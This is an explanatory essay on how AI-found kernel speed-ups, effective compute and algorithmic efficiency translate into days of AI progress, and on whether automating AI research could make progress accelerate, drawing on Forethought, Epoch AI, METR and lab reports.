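### Whole models, against weak and strong baselines

Together AI, a cloud company that runs open models for customers, reports gains in tokens per second, which is closer to what a customer pays for. Its announcement of November 4, 2026, *Together Compiler*, introduced a system whose agents optimise new open models in under 24 hours and achieve "up to 3.7x higher throughput". According to Cross (2026), in *GPU Kernel Optimization Gets 3.7x Boost via Together AI*, the figure comes from the company's own benchmarks and refers to tokens per GPU on AMD's MI355X. The agents test hundreds of candidates in a single run, and an engineer has to approve every change before it is used for customers'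 requests.

A 3.7-fold gain in throughput means that the same chips can do the same work in 27% of the time. By Amdahl's law, the optimised components must have taken up at least 73% of the original running time. But 3.7× is a best case, and Cross does not name the baseline software. For a model released the day before, on a chip that fewer engineers write for, the baseline may have been code that nobody had tuned.

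The company's other figure has a clearer baseline, because Together AI's *Last year we built megakernels. This year we deleted them* compares the agents' code with megakernels that experts had written and optimised by hand. A megakernel combines the work of many kernels into one, which avoids the delay of starting each separately. On a B200, the agents' version of Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, produced 2,118 tokens per second, compared with 1,649 for the megakernels. This is a whole-model speed-up of 1.28×, or a time saving of 22%. The time spent starting kernels matters more in a small model, where each kernel has little work to do, so a larger model might gain less.

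A weak baseline can add a lot to a measured speedup. In *LLM4LLM*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026) used an academic system of the same name to optimise ten language models, and timed each complete model. The models ran on average 3.91 times as fast on an A100 and 6.98 times as fast on an H100. However, the baseline was PyTorch running one operation at a time, without its compiler, and few companies would serve a large model that way.

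The averages also combine very different models. Four of the ten are transformers, from the Qwen3 and Llama 2 families, with average speedups of 2.17× on the A100 and 2.53× on the H100. The four Mamba models replace attention with a running summary of the text, and the two RecurrentGemma models replace much of it this way. The smallest Mamba model became 33 times as fast on the H100 because plain PyTorch runs its central operation very slowly. Mamba's developers had already written fast kernels for that operation, and the generated code was sometimes faster than those kernels and sometimes slower. Results against FlashAttention were also mixed. A company that already uses expert kernels should therefore expect a much smaller speedup than 3.91×.

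### Why a kernel can lose its gain inside a model

The s that an engineer measures on a test bench and puts into Amdahl's law may not hold inside a model. Zeng and colleagues describe an AI-written convolution layer that was much faster than the original in isolation but made the complete model slower. In the test, the layer read fresh inputs from main memory each time. In the model, the previous layer had just produced the inputs, so they were still in the chip's cache. The AI-written layer was good at fetching data from main memory, but little of its input had to come from there when it ran inside the model.

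A second problem is that some errors appear only in the full program. For example, a kernel may read slightly beyond the end of its input. In a small test, the neighbouring memory usually belongs to the same program, so the read returns a meaningless number without raising an error. In a complete model, the same read can reach memory the program isn't allowed to access and crash it.

A language model first processes the whole prompt at once, then produces the answer one token at a time. An attention kernel that speeds up the first phase may not work at all in the second, where each step handles a single new query.

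LLM4LLM deals with these problems by starting and ending with the complete model. It runs the user's own program and measures each component's share of the time spent in each phase. It weights these shares by how much each phase matters, adds them up, and works on the components with the highest totals. If the weights are the phases' shares of running time, a component's total is f. For example, suppose a program spends 20% of its time on prompts and 80% on answers, and a component takes up 40% of the first phase and 10% of the second. Its f is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 16%. A kernel that doubles the component's speed only on prompts saves 4% of the total running time, and one that doubles it in both phases saves 8%.

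When the search finds a promising kernel, LLM4LLM inserts it into the model and times the whole program again. It keeps the kernel only if the answers are still correct and the total time falls by at least a set amount. This test would have rejected the convolution layer, which would have ranked near the top by kernel speed.

Faster kernels can greatly speed up a complete, well-tuned model if they account for enough of its running time. PyTorch's *Generalized dot product attention* describes a kernel project at Meta and does not present it as an AI discovery. The project's attention kernel for B200s ran up to 2 times as fast as Meta's earlier version in the forward pass and up to 1.6 times in the backward pass. Applying the same design to other kernels across the model raised training throughput by more than 30%, cutting training time by at least 23%. If none of the kernels more than doubled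 in speed, they must have taken up at least 46% of the original training time, about nine times the share of AlphaEvolve's kernel in Gemini.

### Multiplying small gains

Most gains in well-tuned systems are a few percent each, so a large improvement usually requires many of them. Baseten, a company that runs AI models for its customers, cut the running time of one version of the image generator Qwen-Image from 245.6 to 141.8 milliseconds in a series of steps. In one step, it prepared some constant numbers once, when the model loads, instead of repeatedly. This saved 7.3% of the total time on one of the models Baseten optimised. Seven successive savings of 7.3% would reduce 245.6 milliseconds to 144.5, close to the actual result.

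Each improvement saves a share of the time left by the previous ones, so the remaining shares multiply. Seven savings of 7.3% leave 0.927⁷ = 58.8% of the original time, a total saving of 41.2% rather than the 51.1% obtained by adding them. By the same calculation, twenty improvements the size of Gemini's tiling rule would save 18.2%.

A full example combines both rules. The savings of separate components add up within one training step, and gains that affect the whole run multiply. Assume that a step takes 100 milliseconds and that its parts do not overlap:

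| Part of the step | Old time | Assumed speed-up | New time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | 55 ms | 1.05× | 52.4 ms |
| Attention | 20 ms | 1.10× | 18.2 ms |
| Small memory-bound operations | 10 ms | 1.50× | 6.7 ms |
| Waiting for other chips | 15 ms | none | 15.0 ms |
| Total | 100 ms | 1.084× | 92.2 ms |

The largest speed-up, 1.50×, saves 3.3 milliseconds, and the smallest, 1.05×, still saves 2.6 milliseconds because it applies to more than half of the step. If quicker recovery from hardware failures also lets the chips complete 3% more steps per day, and better scheduling adds another 0.7%, the run proceeds 1.084 × 1.03 × 1.007 = 1.125 times as fast. It takes 11% less time, although no single change saved more than about 3%. Waiting for other chips now takes up 16% of each step instead of 15%, and faster kernels will not reduce that wait.

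## How much AI progress a given saving buys

Five modest improvements made the training run at the end of the last section 1.125 times as fast. How much AI progress that speedup produces depends on how fast the field is already moving and on what the developer does with the saved computing time. Forecasters measure faster code and better training methods on one scale, effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the developer's efficiency in using it.

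### The factors of effective compute

For a training run,

effective compute = chips × peak rate per chip × time × utilisation × algorithmic efficiency

The first four factors give the number of arithmetic operations in the run. Algorithmic efficiency compares the training method with a reference method, so a value of 2 means the run needs half as many operations as the reference method would to reach the same capability.

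Suppose 10,000 H100s run for 90 days at 40% utilisation, with an algorithmic efficiency of 2 (all assumed figures). They carry out 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations, which gives 6.2 × 10²⁵ of effective compute. Raising any one factor by 10% raises effective compute to 6.8 × 10²⁵, so a 10% gain from kernels helps as much as a 10% gain from a better training method, although the two differ in how much they can be improved.

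| Gain | Factor it raises | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Faster kernels, better tile sizes | utilisation | 100% of the peak rate |
| Fewer multiplications, as in Strassen's method | utilisation, as usually counted | memory traffic, lost precision |
| Better scheduling of jobs | chips available | no machine left idle |
| Quicker recovery from failures | time | no hours lost |
| New chips | peak rate per chip | chip design and manufacturing |
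| New model designs, better data | algorithmic efficiency | unknown |

Strassen's method counts as a gain in utilisation because the usual count of training operations, 6 × parameters × tokens, assumes textbook matrix multiplication. A kernel that skipped some of those multiplications would finish sooner, but the counted total would stay the same.

To estimate what two Chinese companies spent on training, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes a utilisation of 15% to 35% for the main stage. At 35%, perfect kernels could speed up a run by at most 2.9×, and a developer can get that gain only once.

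Much low-level work only stops utilisation from falling. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a blog post, gives the example of a developer that trains at 60% utilisation and then buys more chips. Delays in the larger network cut utilisation to 40%, and engineers bring it back to 60%. Their work raises output 1.5×, but because utilisation is the same as before the purchase, the growth in chips already accounts for that gain. Multiplying the growth in compute by 1.5 would count it twice.

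### From a speed-up to days

If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, it grows by gᵗ in t years. A one-off gain of factor s is therefore worth the time t at which gᵗ = s:

t = ln s ÷ ln g

If g is 3, a run that takes 1% less time has s = 1 ÷ 0.99 = 1.0101, so t is 0.01005 ÷ 1.0986 = 0.0091 years, or about 3 days. A 1.25× speed-up corresponds to about 74 days. Here s must be the speed-up of the whole system. Using AlphaEvolve's 1.23× kernel speed-up instead of the 1% saved in Gemini's training would overstate t about twentyfold.

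Current growth is much faster than 3× a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, shows that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. Anson Ho's best guess for algorithmic efficiency, including better data, was 10× a year in Epoch AI's February 2026 newsletter, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. Multiplying the two central figures gives a g of 50.

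| Yearly growth, g | 1% less time | 1.125× | 1.25× | 2× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (assumption) | 3.3 days | 39 days | 74 days | 230 days |
| 5 (training compute alone) | 2.3 days | 27 days | 51 days | 157 days |
| 8 (both low ends, 4 × 2) | 1.8 days | 21 days | 39 days | 122 days |
| 50 (central, 5 × 10) | 0.9 days | 11 days | 21 days | 65 days |
| 300 (both high ends, 6 × 50) | 0.6 days | 8 days | 14 days | 44 days |

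At the central estimate, a 1% saving like Gemini's is worth about one day of AI progress, and the five improvements from the last section are worth about 11 days. Perfect kernels, which would raise utilisation from 35% to 100%, would be worth about 98 days.

The faster the field moves, the sooner it would achieve the same saving by other means, so the fewer days that saving is worth. The number of days is inversely proportional to the logarithm of g, so raising g from 3 to 50, a factor of about 17, divides the days by only 3.6. The conversion is therefore more reliable than the estimates of g.

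Growth in training compute may also slow. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, training runs have been getting about 1.4 times as long each year, and runs much longer than a year are unlikely. If they stopped getting longer, the 5× annual growth in training compute would fall to about 3.6×. The leading labs have also been growing faster than the world's supply of AI chips, and Epoch AI expects this to become harder once they hold a larger share of that supply. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows by about 2.5× a year. If growth in training compute slowed to that rate and software progress stayed at 10× a year, a 1% saving would be worth 1.1 days of progress instead of 0.9.

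A day in this table means that the developer reaches each later level of effective compute one day sooner, while the growth rate stays the same. The next section covers whether some gains also raise the rate. The trend already includes the work of human kernel engineers, so if an AI system finds an improvement that they would have found three months later, the developer is ahead for only those three months.

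### How researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency

The number of chips in a cluster is a matter of record, but algorithmic efficiency has to be inferred from how well models perform. Ho and colleagues made the best-known attempt in 2024. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text, and started from a formula for a model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token:

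loss = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. N and D then count for more each year, as if newer models had more parameters and more training text than they really had. The yearly increase that best fits the data is the rate of algorithmic progress.

By this method, the compute needed for a given loss halved about every 8 months (95% interval roughly 5 to 14 months), a gain of 2.8× a year. Over 2014 to 2023, that trend gives a total gain of about 22,000×, though later papers quote this figure for 2012 to 2023, the span of the data. Physical compute grew about a million-fold between 2014 and 2023, so it contributed more than algorithms did.

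Ho and colleagues warned against relying on the 22,000× figure. No two models in their data differ by that much in efficiency, and their method can't separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better data. It also assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given time. Anson Ho, the paper's lead author, now calls that assumption "clearly false" and takes seriously Parker Whitfill's argument that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times lower.

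The later estimates that Ho lists have central values from 3× to 20× a year, with error bars running from about 1.1× to 300×. They mostly leave out post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant or teaches it to reason step by step, because developers publish little about how much compute it takes. Ho's 10× is a judgement meant to allow for both the uncertainty and this omission.

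### Taking the 22,000× apart

If efficiency really rose 22,000-fold, we should be able to list the inventions responsible. Hans Gundlach, Alex Fogelson and colleagues tried to do this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

They began with ablation experiments, in which they replaced one part of a small modern transformer at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. The parts included the activation function, the method of encoding word order, the step that keeps the model's numbers in a stable range, and the optimiser, which adjusts the weights during training. Most of these improvements reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than 2.

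Multiplying the individual gains since the LSTM, the design that transformers replaced, gives 21.7×. When the team measured them in combination, the gain was only 7.9×, because some of the improvements overlap. Multiplying is safe for gains in separate factors of effective compute, such as utilisation and time, but it can overstate the total when several changes affect the same training method.

Some improvements were too hard to test this way, so the team took estimates from other papers: 2× for mixture-of-experts models, up to 3× for better data and about 1.6× for better tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9× gives about 76×, which leaves a factor of roughly 290 unexplained.

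The second set of experiments looked for the missing factor in the size of the training run. The team trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, up to about 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to the best results of each design:

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

C is the training compute, and 1.9 is the estimated error that no model could remove. The exponent α measures how quickly extra compute reduces the rest. It was 0.093 for modern transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs, so the gap between the two designs widens as runs get larger. To reach a loss that takes a transformer about 10¹⁵ operations, an LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute. To reach a lower loss that takes the transformer about 27 times as much compute as before, the LSTM needs 29 times as much as the transformer. These exponents imply that every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4.

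A transformer without the main improvements since 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, close to that of a modern transformer, so those improvements help by about the same factor at any size.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to the budgets of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations:

| Source of the gain | Estimated factor in 2023 | Grows with compute? |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352× | yes |
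| Chinchilla rebalancing of model size and data | 3.7× | yes |
| All the other improvements counted | 2.6× | no |
| Total | about 3,360× | |

These figures come from the paper's latest revision. The abstract on ICML's website has an older total of 6,930×. The newer total leaves a factor of 6.5 of the 22,000× unexplained, which the team suggests may come from better data, many small inventions, or errors in the extrapolation.

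The extrapolation is the weak point, because the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations and the curve has to hold over another five orders of magnitude. When the team varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ operations, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. Better-tuned LSTMs might also have scaled better, since few researchers have studied how to scale them. I think the claim that large gains depend on scale is much safer than any particular total.

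The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Suppose developers stop inventing new algorithms and train the same mixture-of-experts transformer on budgets that grow 4.1× a year. Its efficiency appears to rise by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at 2× relative to an ordinary transformer. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) takes this as weak evidence that past rates are a poor guide to future ones.

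A faster kernel is worth more days of progress if software progress depends on scale. If all software progress came from running the same methods at larger scale, spending the saving on a larger run would also bring some of that extra efficiency. The efficiency gains would raise ln s and ln g in the same proportion and so cancel out. The right value of g would then be the growth of physical compute alone, 5×, and a 1% saving would be worth 2.3 days. If software progress were entirely independent of scale, the same saving would be worth 0.9 days. The true value is probably between the two.

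### Data, and what to call the gains

Ho doubts that new algorithms account for most of the 10× yearly gain in efficiency. At that rate, efficiency would have risen about a million-fold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet their designs are fairly similar. Ho suggests that scale dependence and better data are both important, and considers Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) the best argument that data accounts for most of the gain.

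Millidge compares Llama 2, which was trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, with the later Qwen3, which was trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 would probably do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but no benchmark tests that. Developers also spend heavily on data. Surge AI, a data supplier, had passed $1 billion in revenue by August 2025.

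Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, can appear to save a lot of compute. DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. But such figures usually leave out the compute used to train the teacher, and distillation doesn't let a developer build a better model than the best one it already has.

Ho is not sure that data explains everything, since some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress. But capabilities improved in the year before the post without much growth in training compute, and better data explains that more easily than scale does. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page now groups algorithms, data quality and training techniques under one heading.

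People also disagree about whether the term should include kernels. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about 4× a year, and his figure included ways of running a model more efficiently on its hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that this figure double-counts gains that already appear as more or better chips. It estimates that changes to the core learning method since 2018, apart from the transformer itself and Chinchilla rebalancing, add up to perhaps 10×.

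The same post makes a rough guess at how much kernels and similar optimisations have contributed to cheaper training. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. In 2026 a small open project called nanochat matched its performance on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, about 600 times less. The post splits this into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from optimisations such as faster kernels, and 8 from better data. On a logarithmic scale, the optimisations account for 14% of the fall in cost over seven years. The writer has no experience of training language models and did not check the split in detail, but the split fits the argument that data quality has no obvious limit of the kind that utilisation has.

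### What the developer does with the saving

The conversion assumes that a developer puts the whole saving into a larger training run. The developer could instead pay less for the same run, do more experiments or serve more users.

A cheaper training run produces the same model. A 1% saving on a 90-day run also lets the developer finish about 0.9 days sooner. Capability advances further only if the developer spends the money saved on more research or computing.

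A larger training run does advance capability, but final runs are a small part of what developers spend on research and development (R&D) compute. Denain and Wu put the share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax. The rest goes to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never release. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, so a kernel that cut the cost of only the final runs by 1% would have saved about $5 million, while a kernel in a shared library that cut the cost of every R&D job by 1% would have saved about $50 million.

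More experiments can advance capability by finding better training methods, though nobody can reliably estimate how many days of progress a given number of experiments yields. Some methods matter more in large models, which is a reason to run larger experiments. Epoch AI cites multi-query attention, which cuts the memory that attention needs. Researchers tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, which had memory to spare, so it looked unimportant, but it later became crucial for large models.

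Serving more users does not change the model. However, some of the code that serves users is also used in training, because reinforcement learning, which improves a model by scoring its attempts, requires the model to generate a lot of text. A kernel that speeds up answers can therefore speed up this stage of training too.

In this example, a developer splits its compute 60 to 40 between R&D and users. Anthropic's split was roughly the same in 2025, when Epoch AI estimates it spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on running its models. We assume that better kernels make everything 1.1 times as fast, which turns 100 units of capacity into 110, and that training runs keep their share of R&D.

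| Use of the 10 extra units | R&D | Users | Progress at g = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All for users | 60 | 50 | none |
| Split as before | 66 | 44 | 9 days |
| All for R&D | 70 | 40 | 14 days |

Demand pushes the outcome towards the first row. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an estimate that the number of tokens the world can serve is growing 3–4× a year, while demand is growing about 10×. Training and serving customers compete for the same chips, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs. However, revenue from serving more users can pay for larger training runs later. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026 put the growth of Anthropic's compute spending at 4× a year, so the company is buying far more extra capacity than a 1.1× speed-up would give it.

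## Whether the gains feed further gains

A developer that spends a 1.1× speed-up on research gets ahead by a week or two and then continues at its old pace. The speed-up would be worth far more if the extra computing helped AI systems find the next improvement sooner, and that improvement helped them find another. The argument that this will happen has four premises:

1. AI systems can find the improvements themselves.
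2. Developers put the savings into more AI research.
3. More research yields more efficiency.
4. The gains do not run out first.

AI systems such as NVIDIA's AVO agent can already find faster kernels, partly because a test on a single chip shows whether a change worked. Research on training methods is harder to automate, because results arrive more slowly and someone has to judge which experiment to run next. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic tested Claude's judgement at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement about the next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

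### The Forethought model

The best-known model of this feedback comes from the research organisation Forethought. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) asked what would happen if AI systems took over all the work of improving AI software, including training methods, data and the tools around a model. They hold the number of chips fixed, so any acceleration has to come from software.

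Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, which speeds up research. But the easiest improvements come first, so each doubling of efficiency takes more research than the one before.

Eth and Davidson's example starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. Each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last in the case where progress fades, and 1.5 times as many in the case where it accelerates.

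| Round | AI researchers | Fading case | Accelerating case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months |
| 2 | 2 | 6 papers, 3 months | 3 papers, 1.5 months |
| 3 | 4 | 18 papers, 4.5 months | 4.5 papers, 1.1 months |

Research gets harder in both cases, but rounds take longer only if the work grows faster than the workforce. If the workforce doubles each round while the work triples, each round takes 50% longer than the last. If the work grows by only half, each round takes 25% less time. If rounds kept shrinking at that rate, progress would become unlimited after 8 months, which is impossible, so the pattern has to break down before then.

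A single number, the returns to research effort or r, captures this balance. It is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, while the workforce has doubled in the meantime, so

time for a doubling ÷ time for the previous doubling = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

At r = 1, the ratio is 1 and software keeps doubling at a steady pace. When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and when r is below 1, each takes longer. In the table, r is 0.63 in the fading case and 1.71 in the accelerating case.

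Suppose the first doubling takes a month. The next three take 41, 55 and 74 days if r is 0.7, but 19, 12 and 7.6 days if r is 3. Progress that slows can still be fast at first, since at r = 0.7 software improves about 30-fold in slightly less than a year.

In the example, all the chips go to research, but a constant share would have the same effect. If research always gets 60% of a developer's capacity, research capacity doubles whenever total capacity does. The feedback weakens when that share falls, which may happen while user demand grows faster than supply. Suppose efficiency doubles but users take so much of the new capacity that the research workforce grows only 1.5×. The second round of the accelerating case then takes 3 ÷ 1.5 = 2 months, as long as the first, so the acceleration disappears.

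In this model, a faster kernel gives a one-off increase in the number of AI researchers that the chips can run. Making kernels 1.1× as fast across all research computing shortens every later round by 9%, whether r is 0.7 or 3. The speedup does not change r, so it cannot make progress accelerate where it would otherwise fade.

### Estimates of the returns

Human researchers still do much of the work, but r can be estimated the same way, by comparing growth in efficiency with growth in research effort. Eth and Davidson collected estimates from several fields, most of them by Epoch AI. The last column below applies the formula above to each value.

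| Field | Estimate of r | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 19% longer |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 6% shorter |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 18% shorter |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 1.6 | 23% shorter |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | 39% shorter |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | 41% shorter |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these fields, but its range of 0.8 to 2.4 includes both fading and acceleration. The estimate also measures research effort by counting published researchers, although some contribute far more than others. The figure for algorithms in general is even cruder. It is a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year divided by 7%, roughly the yearly growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

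These figures mostly leave out post-training and new capabilities. Eth and Davidson think each could raise r by up to a factor of 2, and they settle on a range of about 1 to 4 for r.

The estimates already account for the common objection that ideas get harder to find, because r measures how much extra research each new doubling takes. An r of 1.4 means that each doubling needs 64% more research than the last, so a workforce that doubles each time can still complete each one faster.

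### Experiments need chips

Researchers test their ideas by training models, and more researchers, human or artificial, would still need chips to do this. The historical estimates of r come from years when computing power grew rapidly, so the progress attributed to researchers may have come partly from having more chips for experiments.

A fixed number of experiments can greatly weaken this feedback. If research output depends equally on researchers and experiments, growing with the square root of each, then doubling only the AI researchers multiplies output by just 1.41. The second round of the accelerating case then takes 2.1 months instead of 1.5, and the third takes 2.25, so the speed-up fades. Under this assumption, progress accelerates only if r is above 2, rather than above 1.

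Eth and Davidson offer several replies. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the number of experiments can grow even if the number of chips stays the same. Small experiments can also stand in for large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. AI researchers could find bugs before a run begins and stop the run once the result is clear. They could also turn to work that needs few chips, such as improving prompts and tools.

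The reply about experiments needing less compute is weaker than it looks, because as models improve, an experiment may have to use a larger model to be informative, which uses up the saving. Eth and Davidson acknowledge this, and for fixed hardware they lower their range for r to about 0.5 to 2. When r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and when r is 2, it takes 29% less time. They put the chance of acceleration at 30% to 60%, assuming that AI can do all the research, the number of chips stays fixed and people do not intervene.

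Training time could also slow the feedback, because a new generation of AI researchers may take months to train. Developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 75% as long as the one before, the total stays under 8 months however many runs there are. At 90%, the total stays under 20 months. Training time would then delay an acceleration without preventing it, but the developer would have less of each gain left for making models more capable.

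### Advances that work only at large scale

Small experiments don't help much if the best ideas look useless in small models. Henry Josephson of the University of Chicago's XLab argues in a guest post for Epoch AI's newsletter that they often have. His team traced the designs of several families of language models and tested some of the improvements on a small version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters.

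Three improvements that help at any size, including FlashAttention, together cut the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of about 3.5. The transformer design cuts it by a factor of 10 to 50, but only in large models. Josephson estimates that such scale-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the total gain so far. Gundlach and colleagues also found scale dependence in their experiments, where the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute.

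Tom Davidson objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though few runs are at the frontier. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading lab now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more computing power than independent researchers have. On this view, an AI system doing research would need a great many chips to find the next transformer, though not a full frontier run.

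The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 supports parts of both positions. Its final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours, about an eleventh of what Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took on more powerful chips. DeepSeek therefore made large gains with limited hardware, but its most important improvements work best at scale.

Josephson's evidence comes from tests that used one small model, measured only how well it predicted text, and left out post-training, where researchers often work with smaller models. The evidence is strongest for basic changes to a model's design and provides little information about methods that improve a model after its main training run.

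Scale also matters to the estimates of r. When computing grows, researchers can look for easy improvements at each new scale, where nobody has searched before. If the stock of chips is fixed, those easy improvements run out, and Eth and Davidson accept that returns might then fall faster than they did in the past.

### Kernels have a ceiling

The objection about experiments mostly doesn't apply to kernels, because an agent can time one on a single chip. But utilisation limits how much faster kernels can get, because a program running at 50% of a chip's peak rate can at most double its speed.

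Suppose each round of AI work closes half of the remaining gap to 100% utilisation. Utilisation rises from 50% to 75%, then to 87.5% and 93.8%. These three rounds give speed-ups of 1.5×, 1.17× and 1.07×, and all later rounds together can add only another 1.07×. More AI researchers would get through the rounds sooner, but the total speed-up still could not exceed 2×.

Growth in the Forethought model would soon hit the same ceiling if it came only from kernels. With r = 3 and a first doubling that takes a month, software doubles twice in about 50 days. Those two doublings would take a program from 25% utilisation to 100%, leaving no room for a third. Some of the room for kernel gains has already been used, since NVIDIA's agent closed about 63% of the gap between PyTorch and the chip's limit on SOL-ExecBench.

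Developers can sometimes raise the maximum speed by using fewer bits per number. An H100 does one-byte arithmetic at twice the rate of two-byte arithmetic, so a model that tolerates the extra rounding can run faster than the two-byte peak allows. However, developers can't repeat this indefinitely, because each reduction leaves fewer bits to remove.

New training methods have no such fixed cap, although their gains must have some limit. Eth and Davidson estimate that a human brain carries out about 10²⁴ operations between birth and productive adulthood, roughly a hundredth of the computation in the largest training runs when they wrote. A training method that matched human learning with that much computation would allow more than six further doublings of efficiency, whereas a kernel at 50% utilisation can double its efficiency only once. The comparison with the brain is rough, partly because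 evolution had already shaped the brain before it began to learn.

The argument that gains feed further gains is weakest for low-level code. AI systems can find and test kernel improvements with little computing or human judgement, but those improvements run out. Training methods could keep improving for much longer, but testing them takes far more of both.

### How much of the research AI does

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, includes a measure of how much of the company's research and development is done by AI. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that, by this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August.

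IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, describes how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy of categories. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. AI "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a high-level instruction while people supervise.

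The share had been below 1% in February. By August, AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but none of the work was fully autonomous. These figures are evidence about whether AI can do the work, but they do not measure how fast the work goes or how much it improves the models. They also depend on Claude's judgement of its own role.

The share of code that AI writes is even less informative. Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines a day. If the engineer now writes 20 and an AI system writes 80, the AI share is 80% and total output has not changed. If the engineer still writes 100 and the AI system writes 400, the share is also 80%, but output has grown fivefold.

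More code would not increase research output by the same factor, because researchers also read, plan and interpret results. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, worked through the case of researchers at Anthropic producing eight times as much code. If coding took half of their time before, their research output would rise by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8, under a standard economic formula. That assumes each new line of code is worth as much as an old one.

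AI may speed up work by more than it raises the work's value. Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, guessed that AI could write 90% of a company's code while making its engineers less than twice as productive, because much of the extra code would have little value. METR (2026) similarly distinguished speed from value in a survey of how people use AI tools, because people take on extra tasks that AI does quickly but that would not otherwise have been worth doing. A measure of speed can therefore overstate the benefit.

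### Whether progress has sped up

Measuring the models themselves avoids these problems. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above this trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

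A month later the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). The October report tracked capability over time, whereas Kavukcuoglu gave an opinion about what caused the gains. Both could be right if improvements are getting harder to find and AI's help is only enough to keep the pace steady.

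METR staff reached a different result for Anthropic after spending eleven weeks examining the company's internal data for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that an index of Anthropic's models, based on benchmark scores, has been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. The 1.9 estimate is higher than the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected. He had predicted a speed-up of 1.15× to 1.3× for the year, according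 to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

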